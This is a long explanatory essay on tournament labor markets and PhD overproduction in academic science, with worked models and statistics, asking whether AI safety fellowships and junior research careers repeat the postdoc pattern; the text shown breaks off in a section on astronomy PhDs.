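# Tournament labor markets and PhD overproduction in academic science as a precedent for AI safety

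## Scientific careers, AI safety careers, and the argument from precedent

Academic science trains far more PhDs than it hires into permanent faculty posts. According to 2013 figures in the National Academies' *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (2018), 18 percent of US-trained biomedical PhDs had a tenured or tenure-track post six to ten years after the degree. Critics call this PhD overproduction, but whether there are too many PhDs depends on which jobs are counted, because a country can award too many doctorates for its faculty posts and still too few for its companies.

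Economists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why the surplus of PhDs persists: contests reward rank, student and postdoctoral labor is cheap, entrants expect to beat the odds, selection depends partly on luck, and early recognition attracts more recognition. AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, is much younger but now also has many people waiting for jobs. Some people in the field have begun to compare its junior researchers with postdocs. The comparison is useful only if the same causes operate in both fields.

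### The academic career

In the United States, students can enter a PhD program directly after a bachelor's degree, without a master's, according to the 4gravitons blog post *Life Cycle of an Academic Scientist* (2019). They join a professor's research group, work on its problems, and write a thesis. In the life sciences, a PhD took a median of 6.7 years in 2015, down from 7.7 in 1990, according to the National Academies.

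Few doctoral students pay their own way. *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics center for science, counts 274,601 full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in the US in 2024. The main support for 41.5 percent of them was a research assistantship, which is usually a wage for work on a professor's project. Another 23.5 percent relied mainly on teaching assistantships, 15.0 percent on fellowships, and 8.8 percent on their own money. The mix varies widely by subject. Research assistantships are the main support for 63 percent of doctoral students in chemical engineering, while 57 percent of those in mathematics rely mainly on teaching.

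Federal grants fund many assistantships. In *STEM* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes direct federal support, which students and postdocs apply for themselves, from indirect support, which comes out of a larger award to a university. Indirect support typically comes from a grant to a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who holds the grant and runs the research group. In academic year 2021, indirect grants supported 69 percent of the federally funded full-time graduate researchers and 81 percent of the postdocs.

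Agencies set the pay for their own fellowships, while universities set it for everyone on a PI's grant. At the large research universities that gave GAO their data, median pay in academic year 2025 was about $36,000 for students and $62,200 for postdocs. In 2024, median earnings were $82,200 for American workers with a bachelor's degree and $118,500 for those with a doctorate. Both comparison groups include people decades into their careers, and a student may get free tuition on top of the stipend, so these figures overstate the gap for a 26-year-old.

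A postdoc is a temporary research job after the PhD, officially for further training, or the person who holds that job. One appointment usually lasts one to three years, and a scientist may hold several, often in different countries. For several decades up to the mid-2000s, the whole postdoc stage in biomedicine lasted about 4.5 years, and roughly a fifth of the postdocs of 2005 had spent seven years or more in such jobs.

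Federal agencies were the main source of support for 48.1 percent of the 69,877 US postdocs in 2024, and their own institutions for 25.2 percent, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*. NCSES's *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees* shows that research grants paid 42,520 of them and fellowships only 6,690. In practice, a postdoc on a grant works as staff for the principal investigator (PI). The National Academies noted in 2018 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, reviewed training plans for its own fellowships but did not require one from a PI who hired a postdoc on a research grant.

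The next step, a tenure-track post, is the scarce one. It is a probationary professorship that involves both teaching and research. The university pays the salary, and in biomedicine it may also provide more than $1 million in startup funds. After a period of commonly about six years, the university either lets the professor go or grants tenure, which means it can end the appointment only for serious cause.

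An assistant professor can become a PI before getting tenure by winning a first grant, but then has to keep winning grants. The NIH's standard grant runs three to five years, and in 2016 only 28 percent of the more than 40,000 PIs who applied for NIH project grants got one. PIs use these grants to pay the next PhD students and postdocs.

### AI safety research and its employers

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to limit the damage when they do not. In a guide for newcomers on the forum LessWrong, Mikhail divides technical work into empirical and theoretical research. Empirical researchers run experiments on language models, for instance to work out what a model's internal computations represent (interpretability) or to test it for dangerous abilities. Theoretical research is essentially mathematics. Mikhail estimates that more than 80 percent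 of full-time technical researchers are empirical. Other people in the field work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that might constrain AI.

Much of AI safety grew up outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field's alignment branch to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Until quite recently, most academics thought the subject "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. So its researchers built their own training programs and places to publish, and found their own donors.

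AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers alongside the people who build the models. They have the computing power and the money. Transformer estimates that the average PhD stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The companies also decide what their researchers may publish, and a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing drafts. Some safety jobs at these companies involve building safeguards into products rather than doing research. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, learned from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that the companies tend to fill these engineering posts from their existing workforce.

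Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests advanced models, get most of their money from philanthropy. Their best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The publication Transformer counted more than $205 million in grants from it since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals who work on advanced AI. Governments also employ researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities are the fourth kind of employer. Safety researchers at places like the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley follow the ordinary academic career path, so scientific and AI safety careers partly overlap.

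Outside universities, the prize is an ordinary full-time research job without tenure. It is uncertain how many people hold such jobs. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zsolt Kelly-Bene reported finding no public census that separates stable jobs from fellowships, short grants, PhDs and unemployment.

### The usual way in

Few newcomers get such a job right away. Mikhail describes a series of programs, free to participants, that provide skills, contacts and résumé credentials. The first is BlueDot, which rejects few applicants to its two introductory courses, one five days long and the other six. The next, ARENA, is a month of training in deep learning and interpretability that people can also work through alone online.

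The next step is a research fellowship, a funded or part-time program in which newcomers do supervised AI safety research for weeks to months. The fellowships that are easier to enter, such as SPAR, are part-time, online and unpaid. Participants work in small teams under a senior researcher for about three months and can keep their jobs. The aim is a first strong result, preferably a paper at a major machine learning conference. Mikhail warns that this will probably take several fellowships in a row.

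The top rung consists of full-time fellowships, usually paid and in person. For the round that closed in September 2026, MATS offered $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel. It had accepted about 5 percent of applicants that summer. Mikhail considers these fellowships effectively research jobs, and guesses from anecdotes that the median successful applicant already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent. That is a lot to ask of someone entering the field, since a good PhD student in machine learning might need a few years to achieve it.

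Fellows often work for people who could later hire them. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK institute and Redwood Research among the hosts for its 120 fellows, and mentions extensions of six months or more for some. Employers use the programs to assess candidates. In the MATS interviews, direct experience of working with a candidate or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague counted for more than credentials or even publications.

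Some people enter AI safety above entry level. Mikhail advises machine learning researchers with several papers to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. Others arrive in mid-career. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

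### The argument from precedent

Parts of the argument are old. LSE's *How academia resembles a drug gang* (2013) compared junior academics to street dealers who give up income now for a small chance of wealth later, while a shrinking core of insiders lives well. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, has since modeled PhD admissions as a contest for a fixed number of places, so an applicant's output matters only relative to everyone else's. Kelly-Bene extended the comparison to AI safety. He found the sequence of short programs, extensions and fresh applications "really close to the postdoc pattern", though he acknowledged that some fellowships pay well.

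Put as premises, with the evidence that would count against each, the argument runs as follows.

1. The prizes are few, and employers award them by rank. The last stage of MATS admissions for summer 2026 had this form: mentors ranked their applicants, the top of the lists got about 120 offers, and people lower down went on a waitlist. The premise fails for the field as a whole if employers hire anyone who meets a fixed standard and add posts when more people meet it. It also fails if the runners-up find similar work on similar terms elsewhere in the field.

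2. The number of entrants does not adjust to the number of prizes. In a textbook labor market, poor odds put people off. A clear fall in applications after a hiring slowdown would therefore be evidence against this premise. So would fast growth on the other side, with companies and donors creating research jobs about as quickly as newcomers arrive.

3. The people who train entrants gain from having many of them. A PI gets experiments done at a trainee's wage. A fellowship mentor gets a project staffed, and a program with more alumni may have more to show its donors. Against this one would look for mentors who lose more time to supervision than they get back in work, or for programs that hold their intake to what employers can absorb. The people MATS interviewed said that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, which might act as a brake.

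4. Entrants misjudge the odds, or know them and discount them. Misjudgment is easy to test: ask applicants for their chances, then wait. If the forecasts match the results, that half of the premise is gone. Discounting is harder to refute, since a person may quite sensibly accept long odds for work that seems important enough. The telling evidence would be entrants who quit promptly once their own prospects turned bad.

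5. Selection is noisy, and early wins compound. Noise here means the part of a decision that does not track the quality the selectors want to measure. If independent panels choose nearly the same people from the same pile, chance at least is not deciding much, though the panels could still share a bias. Compounding calls for a different test, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. If both groups do equally well some years later, the early win did not matter. Mikhail's ladder at least leaves room for compounding, because each program on a résumé helps with admission to the next.

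6. Those who lose bear most of the cost. For a postdoc who leaves academia the cost is years of lower pay. In AI safety it may be unpaid evenings, repeated applications and a salary given up. Everything here turns on the outside option, the best job or activity open to someone who leaves the contest. If former entrants earn as much as similar people who never tried, and use what they learned, the cost is small. A well-paid fellowship also moves part of it from the fellow to the donor.

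The conclusion of the argument from precedent is that AI safety will waste talent as academia has. "Waste" covers two losses. Able people may spend years competing for positions when they would have done more good, or lived better, elsewhere. The field may also turn away people who would have contributed as much as those it hired. Reducing one loss can increase the other. If programs admit fewer trainees, fewer people lose years, but selectors have to choose earlier and with less evidence.

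Few prizes and a steady inflow of entrants produce a surplus of candidates at any given moment. The surplus lasts only if something keeps the inflow up, and two premises could explain that: trainers benefit from having many trainees, and the odds don't deter entrants. Neither shows that the surplus does harm. If selection were accurate, a crowded contest would be hard on the losers but would at least find the best researchers. If losing did little harm, the contest would be a way to search for talent with little waste. The case for waste therefore depends most on the premises that selection is noisy and that losing harms candidates. Each premise also has to be true of academia, or there is no precedent, and of AI safety, or the precedent does not apply.

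The strength of the argument depends heavily on what counts as a prize. MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If those jobs are lasting, prizes are less scarce than the argument implies, at least for people who reach the top fellowships. Kelly-Bene suspects that many of these alumni are moving between temporary positions, which would fit the comparison with postdocs. Either way, the figure covers only people who were admitted to MATS, and about 95 percent of applicants for summer 2026 were not admitted.

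## What makes a labor market a tournament

Economists call a labor market a tournament when employers award a few prizes according to rank among competitors, not absolute performance. The idea comes from the study of company pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president of a firm, although his skills do not. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, suggested that the president's salary is a prize meant to make everyone below him work for the promotion, and that it may have little to do with what he produces as president.

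### How a prize for rank produces effort

In their model, two workers compete. Each worker's output q is the sum of effort μ and luck ε:

q = μ + ε

Effort here means investment in skill over a whole career rather than hours in a week. Luck covers everything the worker cannot control, including talent that comes to light only slowly. The worker with the higher output gets W1 and the other gets W2, however narrow the margin. Effort has a cost C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. A worker who wins with probability P therefore expects to end up with

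P × W1 + (1 − P) × W2 − C(μ)

Working harder raises the cost for certain and raises P a little. How much it raises P depends on how likely a near tie is, since a small improvement changes the result only when the two outputs are almost level. Let g be the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Identical workers make the same effort in equilibrium, so the density that matters is g(0), and each of them keeps adding effort until

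C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

Contestants work up to the point where the marginal cost of effort equals the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes times the increase in the chance of winning per unit of extra effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes people more willing to enter but doesn't change how hard they work.

Suppose effort μ costs μ²/2, in thousands of dollars, so that its marginal cost is μ, and luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. With a prize gap of 100 and a σ of 5, each worker chooses an effort of 5.6, at a cost of about 16. If σ doubles to 10, near ties become half as likely and effort falls to 2.8. The employer then has to double the prize gap to 200 to restore the original effort.

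Too little luck also causes problems. With a σ of 1, the formula gives an effort of 28, which costs each worker almost 400 for an even chance of winning 100, if the loser gets nothing. Either worker would do better to give up, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests are feasible "only when chance is a significant factor".

Two identical workers make the same effort, so each wins half the time, and chance alone decides the winner even though both worked hard. If a contest's winners are no better than its losers, it therefore doesn't follow that their effort was pointless or that the judges were careless.

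A tournament is not inherently wasteful. A firm that has to compete for workers will set the gap between the winner's and loser's pay so that the marginal cost of effort equals the value of the extra output. If workers are indifferent to risk, this is as efficient as paying them by the piece. The winner earns more than the value of his expected output and the loser earns less by the same amount, as if both had staked part of their pay on the result. A postdoc's low wage could be such a stake, so low pay alone does not prove that the bet is a bad one. But the model assumes that contestants know the prizes and the odds. It also contains no surplus of contestants, so it does not explain PhD overproduction.

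Employers have good reason to rank workers when it is easier to see who is better than to measure how good each one is. Ranking also cancels the effect of luck that affects everyone alike, such as a harsh supervisor or a bad year for the whole firm. Both reasons seem to apply to research, where many people will say which of two theses is stronger but few can put a number on a thesis's value.

People who dislike risk may still prefer piece rates. In one of Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples, only workers with plenty of other income chose the tournament. When workers differ in ability, the weaker ones also gain by entering the contest meant for stronger ones. Contests that mix abilities generally lead some people to work too hard and others too little. Lazear and Rosen expected employers to respond by screening entrants on credentials and past performance, which is roughly what PhD admissions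 committees do.

### Lotteries, queues, examinations and superstars

Several other ways of allocating good jobs also leave many people disappointed. They differ from a tournament in whether extra effort raises a candidate's chances and whether a rival's improvement lowers them.

| Arrangement | What decides who gets the reward | Does extra effort help? | Does it hurt if a rival gets better? |
|---|---|---|---|
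| Tournament | Rank at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery | Chance | No | No, though more tickets do |
| Queue | Time of arrival | No | No |
| Fixed-standard examination | Whether the candidate reaches the pass mark | Yes | No |
| Superstar market | How many customers choose the seller | Yes | Yes, since customers can switch |

A tournament becomes more like a lottery as luck matters more. In the worked example, effort is only 0.28 when σ is 100. In a queue, every competent postdoc would get a faculty post after waiting long enough, so it would make sense to stay. But someone who has fallen far behind in a tournament has reason to leave, and more waiting may only add to the loss.

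Lazear and Rosen showed that an examination with a suitable pass mark and pay gap can give workers the same incentive as competing against a rival in a tournament. When the pool of candidates is stronger, more people pass an examination, but a tournament with fixed prizes has no more winners than before, so more good people lose. Italy's national qualification for professors comes close to an examination. *The Effectiveness of Promotion Incentives for Public Employees* (Nieddu and Pandolfi, 2020) describes the 2012 round, which had three bibliometric thresholds, or minimum scores based on publications and citations. One candidate's success doesn't stop another from qualifying, but those who qualify still need a university to offer them a job.

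Sherwin Rosen, who co-developed the tournament model, published a theory of superstars in the same year. It concerns markets in which one seller can serve a huge audience at little extra cost, as a singer does with a recording, and in which listeners won't accept two mediocre singers in place of one great one. A slightly better singer can capture most of the sales. In such a winner-take-all market, small differences in performance or luck produce very large differences in reward. The prizes depend on what the audience will pay and are not set by an employer.

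Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their peers, though by much less than their success suggests. But Adler has argued since the 1980s, including in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), that a star can emerge from equally talented artists because people enjoy following someone others also know.

Academic science has features of both a winner-take-all market and a tournament. A published result costs almost nothing to copy, so fame can concentrate on a few scientists as it does on singers, and faculty posts are prizes in a tournament. But a tournament doesn't have to be a winner-take-all market. If nine out of ten contestants get a promotion with a small raise, rank still decides who misses out, but the winners earn only a little more than the loser.

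### Tenure, faculty searches and races for priority

A university that gives tenure to every assistant professor whose work is good enough is applying a fixed standard, as an examination does, so a brilliant colleague doesn't reduce anyone else's chances. Tenure review becomes a tournament if the department can afford only one more permanent salary, because the candidates must then compete with each other for it.

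In an intermediate case, a department might promise tenure to anyone with three papers in the leading journals, which have limited space. Wang cites figures from Card and DellaVigna showing that annual submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s. Over the same period, the number of published articles fell, and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15 percent to 6 percent. The department's standard is fixed, but candidates have to win a tournament for journal space to meet it.

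An open faculty search is a clearer case. A committee ranks the applicants for one post, so a strong new applicant lowers everyone else's chances. The committee may also set a minimum standard and leave the post empty if it thinks nobody meets it. It may want a particular specialty, in which case applicants are not really competing on a single scale. And since many universities search at once, a runner-up at one can win at another. These complications affect each applicant's chances, but they do not much change how many applicants get posts, because the number of posts across a discipline is fixed and one person's success leaves fewer for the rest.

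A race for a discovery is a tournament in which scientists are ranked by order of finish. The scientist who publishes first gets most of the credit, and a rival who finishes a week later may get almost none for equally good work. In Lazear and Rosen's model of a firm, the losing worker still produces output that the employer can sell, but the loser of a priority race may have produced a duplicate, useful mainly as confirmation. Lazear and Rosen's proof that tournaments can be efficient does not cover that case, and racing may well draw too much effort into the same problem.

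### Do scientists behave like contestants?

Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the American Society for Cell Biology applied the model to the biosciences in 2001. They described a contest for an independent research career, tenure and renown in which a small lead could decide who won. Nearly a third of biologists with PhDs worked 60 or more hours a week, compared with 24 percent of other scientists with PhDs. In the early 1990s, bioscientists published 6.7 papers a year, compared with 4.7 in other fields. One PI told the group that a lab with three postdocs who worked all the time was more likely to publish first than a lab with two who took weekends off. This gives PIs a reason to want more cheap labor.

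Bioscientists found it hard to return to the competition after a break because papers in their field went out of date faster than those in any other science. Among biologists without children, women worked longer hours than men, but mothers worked many fewer hours than fathers.

The group also looked at what newcomers knew about their job prospects. It contacted ten leading biology departments, and none had job placement data available, though professional schools at some of the same universities readily supplied theirs. Ten percent of nearly 100 Harvard undergraduates in the main bioscience course thought they had an excellent chance of a tenure-track job. Despite poor prospects, the biosciences' share of new PhDs grew between 1989 and 1998, and the share of bioscience PhDs going to people who were not US citizens rose from 19.8 to 26.2 percent.

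This evidence fits a tournament, but much of it would fit other explanations too. People also work long hours in jobs that pay by the piece, and some scientists simply like their work. The pay figures fit the theory poorly. Working five more hours a week was associated with about one more publication, and each publication with about 0.9 percent more salary, which amounts to a low piece rate. If competition explains the long hours, the reward must be getting a post or a promotion, which those salary figures do not isolate. A better test would be whether scientists change their effort when the number of posts or rivals changes.

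Italy offers such a test. Checchi, De Fraja and Verzillo (2019), in *Incentives and Careers in Academia*, studied everyone who held an Italian university post between 1990 and 2011, more than 81,000 people. Pay depended on rank and seniority, and universities almost never dismissed anyone for low output, so promotion was nearly the only incentive. The state divided academics into 371 narrow fields and ran promotion contests within each. In an average field and period, about 165 assistant professors could compete for 28 associate professorships, and 145 associate professors for 20 full professorships.

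The contestants in this model differ in ability, unlike Lazear and Rosen's two identical workers. The model treats promotion as an all-pay auction, in which everyone puts in effort but only the highest bidders win. If there are 20 posts, moving up the ranking matters only when it takes someone from 21st place to 20th, so another paper does little for someone certain to finish near the top or the bottom. Adding rivals should therefore make weaker academics work less, and should make strong ones work harder unless competition was already intense.

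The researchers measured effort by publications, relative to the average for full professors in the same field. In their main estimates, when associate professors had 10 percent more competitors, the top tenth published more, by about 2 percent of that average, and the bottom half published less, by about 0.4 percent of it. Contrary to the prediction, assistant professors in the bottom half published slightly more.

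This is the best evidence here that competition encourages some academics and discourages others, but it is fragile. Checchi and colleagues used a second method to allow for the possibility that people choose fields that reward their strengths. With that method, several of the estimated effects of competition changed sign, and the top tenth published less when they had more rivals. The researchers correctly point out that their theory permits either result, depending on how intense the competition already is, but this also makes that part of the theory hard to refute.

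Their findings on the criteria for promotion are more robust. They scored each contest from 0 (the candidates with the weakest publication records won) to 1 (those with the strongest won). The average was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from random choice. In some fields, committees may have cared more about books, teaching or connections. When the score rose by 0.13, output among the top tenth of assistant professors rose by 9 percent of a full professor's average, while output in the bottom half fell by 2.5 percent. The second method also showed gains for the strongest academics and losses for the bottom half. The model had implied that everyone would publish more. Those in the bottom half may have given up on promotion, or put their effort into activities that a count of journal articles leaves out.

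### Taking risks and collecting signals

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take, whereas scientists choose both. *Distributional Competition* (2026) notes that conclusions about how to design a contest can change dramatically when contestants also choose their own risk.

Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, set effort aside and looked only at risk. In their model, N scientists compete for K equal prizes. Each picks one project, which succeeds with probability p and is worthless if it fails. Riskier projects are worth more when they succeed, and the prizes go to the most valuable successes. A scientist who chooses p therefore wins with probability

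p × (probability that fewer than K rivals succeed with riskier projects)

If everyone picks projects with the same risk, a contestant gains by choosing a slightly riskier one, because its success would beat all the others. With few contestants, this leads them to choose different levels of risk. In a very large field, everyone chooses projects with a probability of success p = K/N, where K is the number of prizes and N is the number of contestants. If a quarter of the contestants can win, everyone chooses projects with a one-in-four chance of success. Scarcer prizes therefore lead to bolder research, contrary to the common complaint that competition makes scientists timid. Gross and Bergstrom accept that other incentives favor caution, and argue that contests help to offset them.

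Contestants in the same laboratory can face different odds. Gross and Bergstrom compare ten postdocs competing for three jobs with ten assistant professors, nine of whom will get tenure. The postdocs would take on projects with as little as a 27 percent chance of success, while the assistant professors would refuse many of the projects the postdocs would accept. A postdoc and an assistant professor working on the same paper therefore have reason to disagree about what to attempt.

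The results change when scientists can decline to compete. Suppose that an elite journal can publish a quarter of the scientists in a large field, while an ordinary journal accepts any successful study. If a paper in the elite journal is worth twice as much, half the scientists try for it with projects that have an even chance of success, and the other half choose safe projects for the ordinary journal. If it is worth five times as much, everyone tries for it, with projects that have a one in four chance of success. A larger reward draws in more competitors, and the added competition leads each of them to choose riskier work.

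This depends on judges being able to tell a great result from a good one. Noisier judging reduces the gain from a risky project, and if judges cannot distinguish between successes, everyone should choose the safest project. Nobody has yet tested the model on data. One could compare the projects of postdocs in fields with many openings and fields with few, though fields also differ in how risky their problems are to begin with.

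Wang models an earlier contest, admission to PhD programs. In economics, many graduates now spend a year or more as a professor's research assistant before applying. They accept less than they could earn in finance or technology in return for a strong letter of recommendation, an arrangement Wang calls "hope labor." If generative AI made every assistant equally more productive, more of them would earn strong letters, but the number of PhD places would stay the same, so each letter would help an applicant less. Applicants would then have to produce more papers to keep the same chance of admission.

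Wang proposes a test for this but has not carried it out. If the model is right, successful applicants should have more co-authored papers than before, while the share of assistants who get into the ten leading programs should not rise. That pattern would support the model only modestly, because it follows almost by definition from having fixed places and more strong candidates.

Wang's bolder claim is that assistants' pay will stay flat or fall as recommendation letters lose value, but this does not follow from the model. Assistants accept low pay because they hope for a PhD place. If a letter improves their chances less, a professor should have to pay more to attract the same assistant, unless AI also makes the job easier.

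## How many doctorates are awarded for each faculty post

Models of contests take the number of contestants per prize as given. Estimating that number for academic science requires deciding which posts count as prizes and who is competing for them. PhD overproduction means that universities award more doctorates than there are posts of a stated kind. The narrowest benchmark is faculty posts, meaning tenured and tenure-track jobs. A wider one is all research jobs, including those in companies and government laboratories. The widest is all jobs that call for graduate-level training, whether or not they involve research.

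US biomedicine has about one tenure-track post for every 6.3 new PhDs. Many of the other graduates find research work elsewhere, but about one in three biomedical PhDs leaves research completely, according to *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*. Some of them may have wanted to leave, so that figure doesn't measure a shortage of research jobs. The National Cancer Institute and the consulting firm ICF International made a more direct comparison, between job seekers and openings. They found that in 2014, postdocs and holders of biomedical graduate degrees who were looking for work outnumbered the relevant US openings by more than 8,000, as Callier reported in *Post-Grad Job Prospects*.

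The surplus of PhDs relative to faculty posts is larger in computer science. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) estimated that 87 to 88 percent of computer science PhDs in 2018–2021 would not get a faculty post in the field. Yet *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) described the demand for computer science graduates in general as unmet, and new PhDs also seem to find other work. In 2024, NCSES counted 1,372 new computing PhDs with a definite US job other than a postdoc, of whom 378 were going into academia. Computer science can therefore produce more PhDs than it has faculty posts for while the wider economy still needs more of them, though these counts don't show how many of the nonacademic jobs require a doctorate.

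### The academic reproduction number

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from epidemiology. The basic reproduction number of a disease, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The academic reproduction number is the average number of PhDs one professor graduates over a whole career:

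R0 = (PhDs awarded per year ÷ number of professors) × length of a career in years

Larson and colleagues estimate that US engineering awards 7.8 doctorates for each faculty post. If 1,000 engineering professors each graduate 7.8 PhDs over a 20-year career, together they graduate 390 a year. About 50 professors leave each year, and if universities replace them without adding posts, 390 new PhDs compete for 50 openings. Only 12.8 percent, or 1 in 7.8, can get one. Each professor would need to graduate only one future professor to keep the faculty at its present size.

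The figure of 6.3 for biomedicine implies that 15.9 percent of PhDs can get a tenure-track post. The National Academies found that 18 percent held one six to ten years after the degree, so the calculation seems roughly right. The odds have probably worsened. *Shaping the Future of Research* reports that the share of life science PhDs with a tenure-track post five years after the degree fell from 17.3 percent in 1993 to 10.6 percent in 2010. Many biomedical scientists are still postdocs at that point, so part of the fall could be due to people getting posts later rather than not at all.

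By this measure engineering is more crowded than biomedicine. But engineers have long worked for companies, and only 14 percent of the new engineering PhDs who took US jobs other than postdocs in 2024 went into academia. A high R0 does less harm where most graduates have good alternatives.

Roy and colleagues repeated the engineering calculation for 2006–2021, assuming 20-year careers. R0 averaged 8.1, which gives each PhD a 12.4 percent chance of a faculty post. The chance fell from 18.5 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2014, then settled between 11.3 and 12 percent. R0 averaged 15.4 in materials engineering and 14.8 in nuclear engineering, but only 4.5 in mining.

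Some of the differences between specialties arise because universities can choose which label to report under. Environmental engineering appears to be the most crowded, with an R0 of 17.3, while "civil/environmental" engineering has an R0 of just 3.7. When Roy and colleagues combined these two categories with civil engineering, the R0 was 6.3.

### Adding posts and subtracting the uninterested

The inverse of R0 gives the odds only if the number of posts stays constant. Suppose instead that the faculty grows by 2 percent a year. The 1,000 professors now leave 50 openings and universities create another 20, so 70 of the 390 new PhDs can get a post, or 17.9 percent. If a fraction g of new posts appears each year, careers last L years, and a fraction w of graduates wants a post, the chance for someone who wants one is

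(1 + g × L) ÷ (w × R0)

This assumes that one professor in L leaves each year even while the faculty grows. With an R0 of 7.8 and careers of 20 years, it gives these results:

| Yearly growth in faculty posts | Chance if every graduate wants a post | Chance if half do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 25.6% |
| 2 percent | 17.9% | 35.9% |
| 5 percent | 25.6% | 51.3% |

The faculty would have to grow by 34 percent a year to give every graduate a post. Modest growth improves a graduate's chance of a post only while it lasts, because new professors train students too. After ten years of 2 percent growth, there would be about 1,219 professors and 475 new PhDs a year. If growth then stopped, about 61 professors would leave each year and a graduate's chance would return to 12.8 percent.

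R0 counts graduates who do not want a faculty post. This makes a bigger difference, and it is the main objection to using R0 as a measure of overproduction. In a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students that Roy and colleagues cite, fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. A chemist who always meant to work for a drug company was not competing for a professorship. If only half of graduates compete, their odds are about one in four, which is twice the usual figure but still poor.

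But what people want depends partly on what they think they can get. A student who hoped to be a professor but gave up after seeing the odds no longer counts among those who want a post, so the odds appear to improve even if the number of posts stays the same. This may be happening now. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which fewer young researchers were planning academic careers amid changes in policy on research funding and international students. Asking students at the start of the PhD whether they want a faculty post, then following them for a decade, would give a better estimate.

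Taking a postdoc is stronger evidence of interest in becoming a professor than a survey answer. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that about 33 percent of postdocs in engineering and the physical sciences get a tenure-track post within five or six years of the PhD. That fits the right-hand column of the table reasonably well, although some postdocs don't want to be professors and some professors never held a postdoc.

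### Retirement, competition from abroad and the backlog

Odds calculated from R0 depend on how long professors stay in their posts. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, modeled openings as the sum of new posts and posts that professors leave through retirement, denial of tenure or a move to another sector. The US ended mandatory retirement at 70 for professors in 1994. If an average career lasted 30 years instead of 20 and professors graduated PhDs at the same yearly rate, engineering's R0 would rise from 8.1 to 12.2 and a graduate's chance of a faculty post would fall to 8.2 percent.

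The calculation also compares US doctorates only with US posts, although some American PhDs leave the country and people with foreign doctorates apply for American posts. Temporary visa holders made up 58.3 percent of US postdocs in 2024, though many of them may have earned their PhDs in the US. The odds also differ widely between universities. Roy and colleagues note that 20 percent of universities trained nearly 80 percent of the tenure-track faculty hired in 2011–2020, so a graduate of an obscure department may have much worse odds than one in eight.

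R0 compares yearly flows, but an applicant competes with everyone who is still looking. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives an example in which 500 graduates a year seek 100 faculty jobs. If nobody gives up, 2,000 people are still without a post after five years. The next 500 graduates bring the number of applicants to 2,500, so only about one in 25 will succeed in that round, although there is one job for every five new PhDs. Hundreds of applicants for one job are therefore a poor guide to anyone's chance of eventually getting a post. Anthropology's backlog probably grew after the 2007–2009 recession. Of those who finished in 2004–2009, 591 obtained US faculty posts, compared with 304 of those who finished in 2010–2014, though the later group had had less time to find one.

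The comparison to reproduction also has a deeper problem, because it implies that professors train students to replace themselves. In *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, Boothby, Milojević and colleagues argue that junior researchers are better understood as a workforce, needed for the research they do now. They examined the publication histories of 3.5 million US researchers. Between 1990 and 2010, about 11 percent of researchers left academic research each year, and an average of 126 people entered for every 100 who left. This implies growth of about 3 percent a year (0.11 × 0.26).

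The ratio of 1.26 counts students and postdocs as part of the workforce, so it looks much healthier than the ratio of 7.8. Half of the researchers had published their first paper within about the past five years, and people at that stage were the most likely to leave. Most newcomers were in effect replacing other junior researchers who had just left. Academic research can therefore employ nearly everyone who enters but offer few of them a permanent job. This demand for trainee labor is one reason the supply of PhDs doesn't fall to match the number of faculty openings.

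### Astronomy and computer science

*The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (Metcalfe, 2007) compares the number of US dissertations related to astronomy from 1970 to 2006 with advertisements in the American Astronomical Society's job register. The number of new PhDs rose from 121 in 1982 to 321 in 1995, following a surge in NASA spending, much of it for the Hubble Space Telescope. In 1995 the register advertised 54 tenure-track posts, about one for every six new PhDs. Some graduate departments discussed "birth control", their term for limiting the number of students they admitted.

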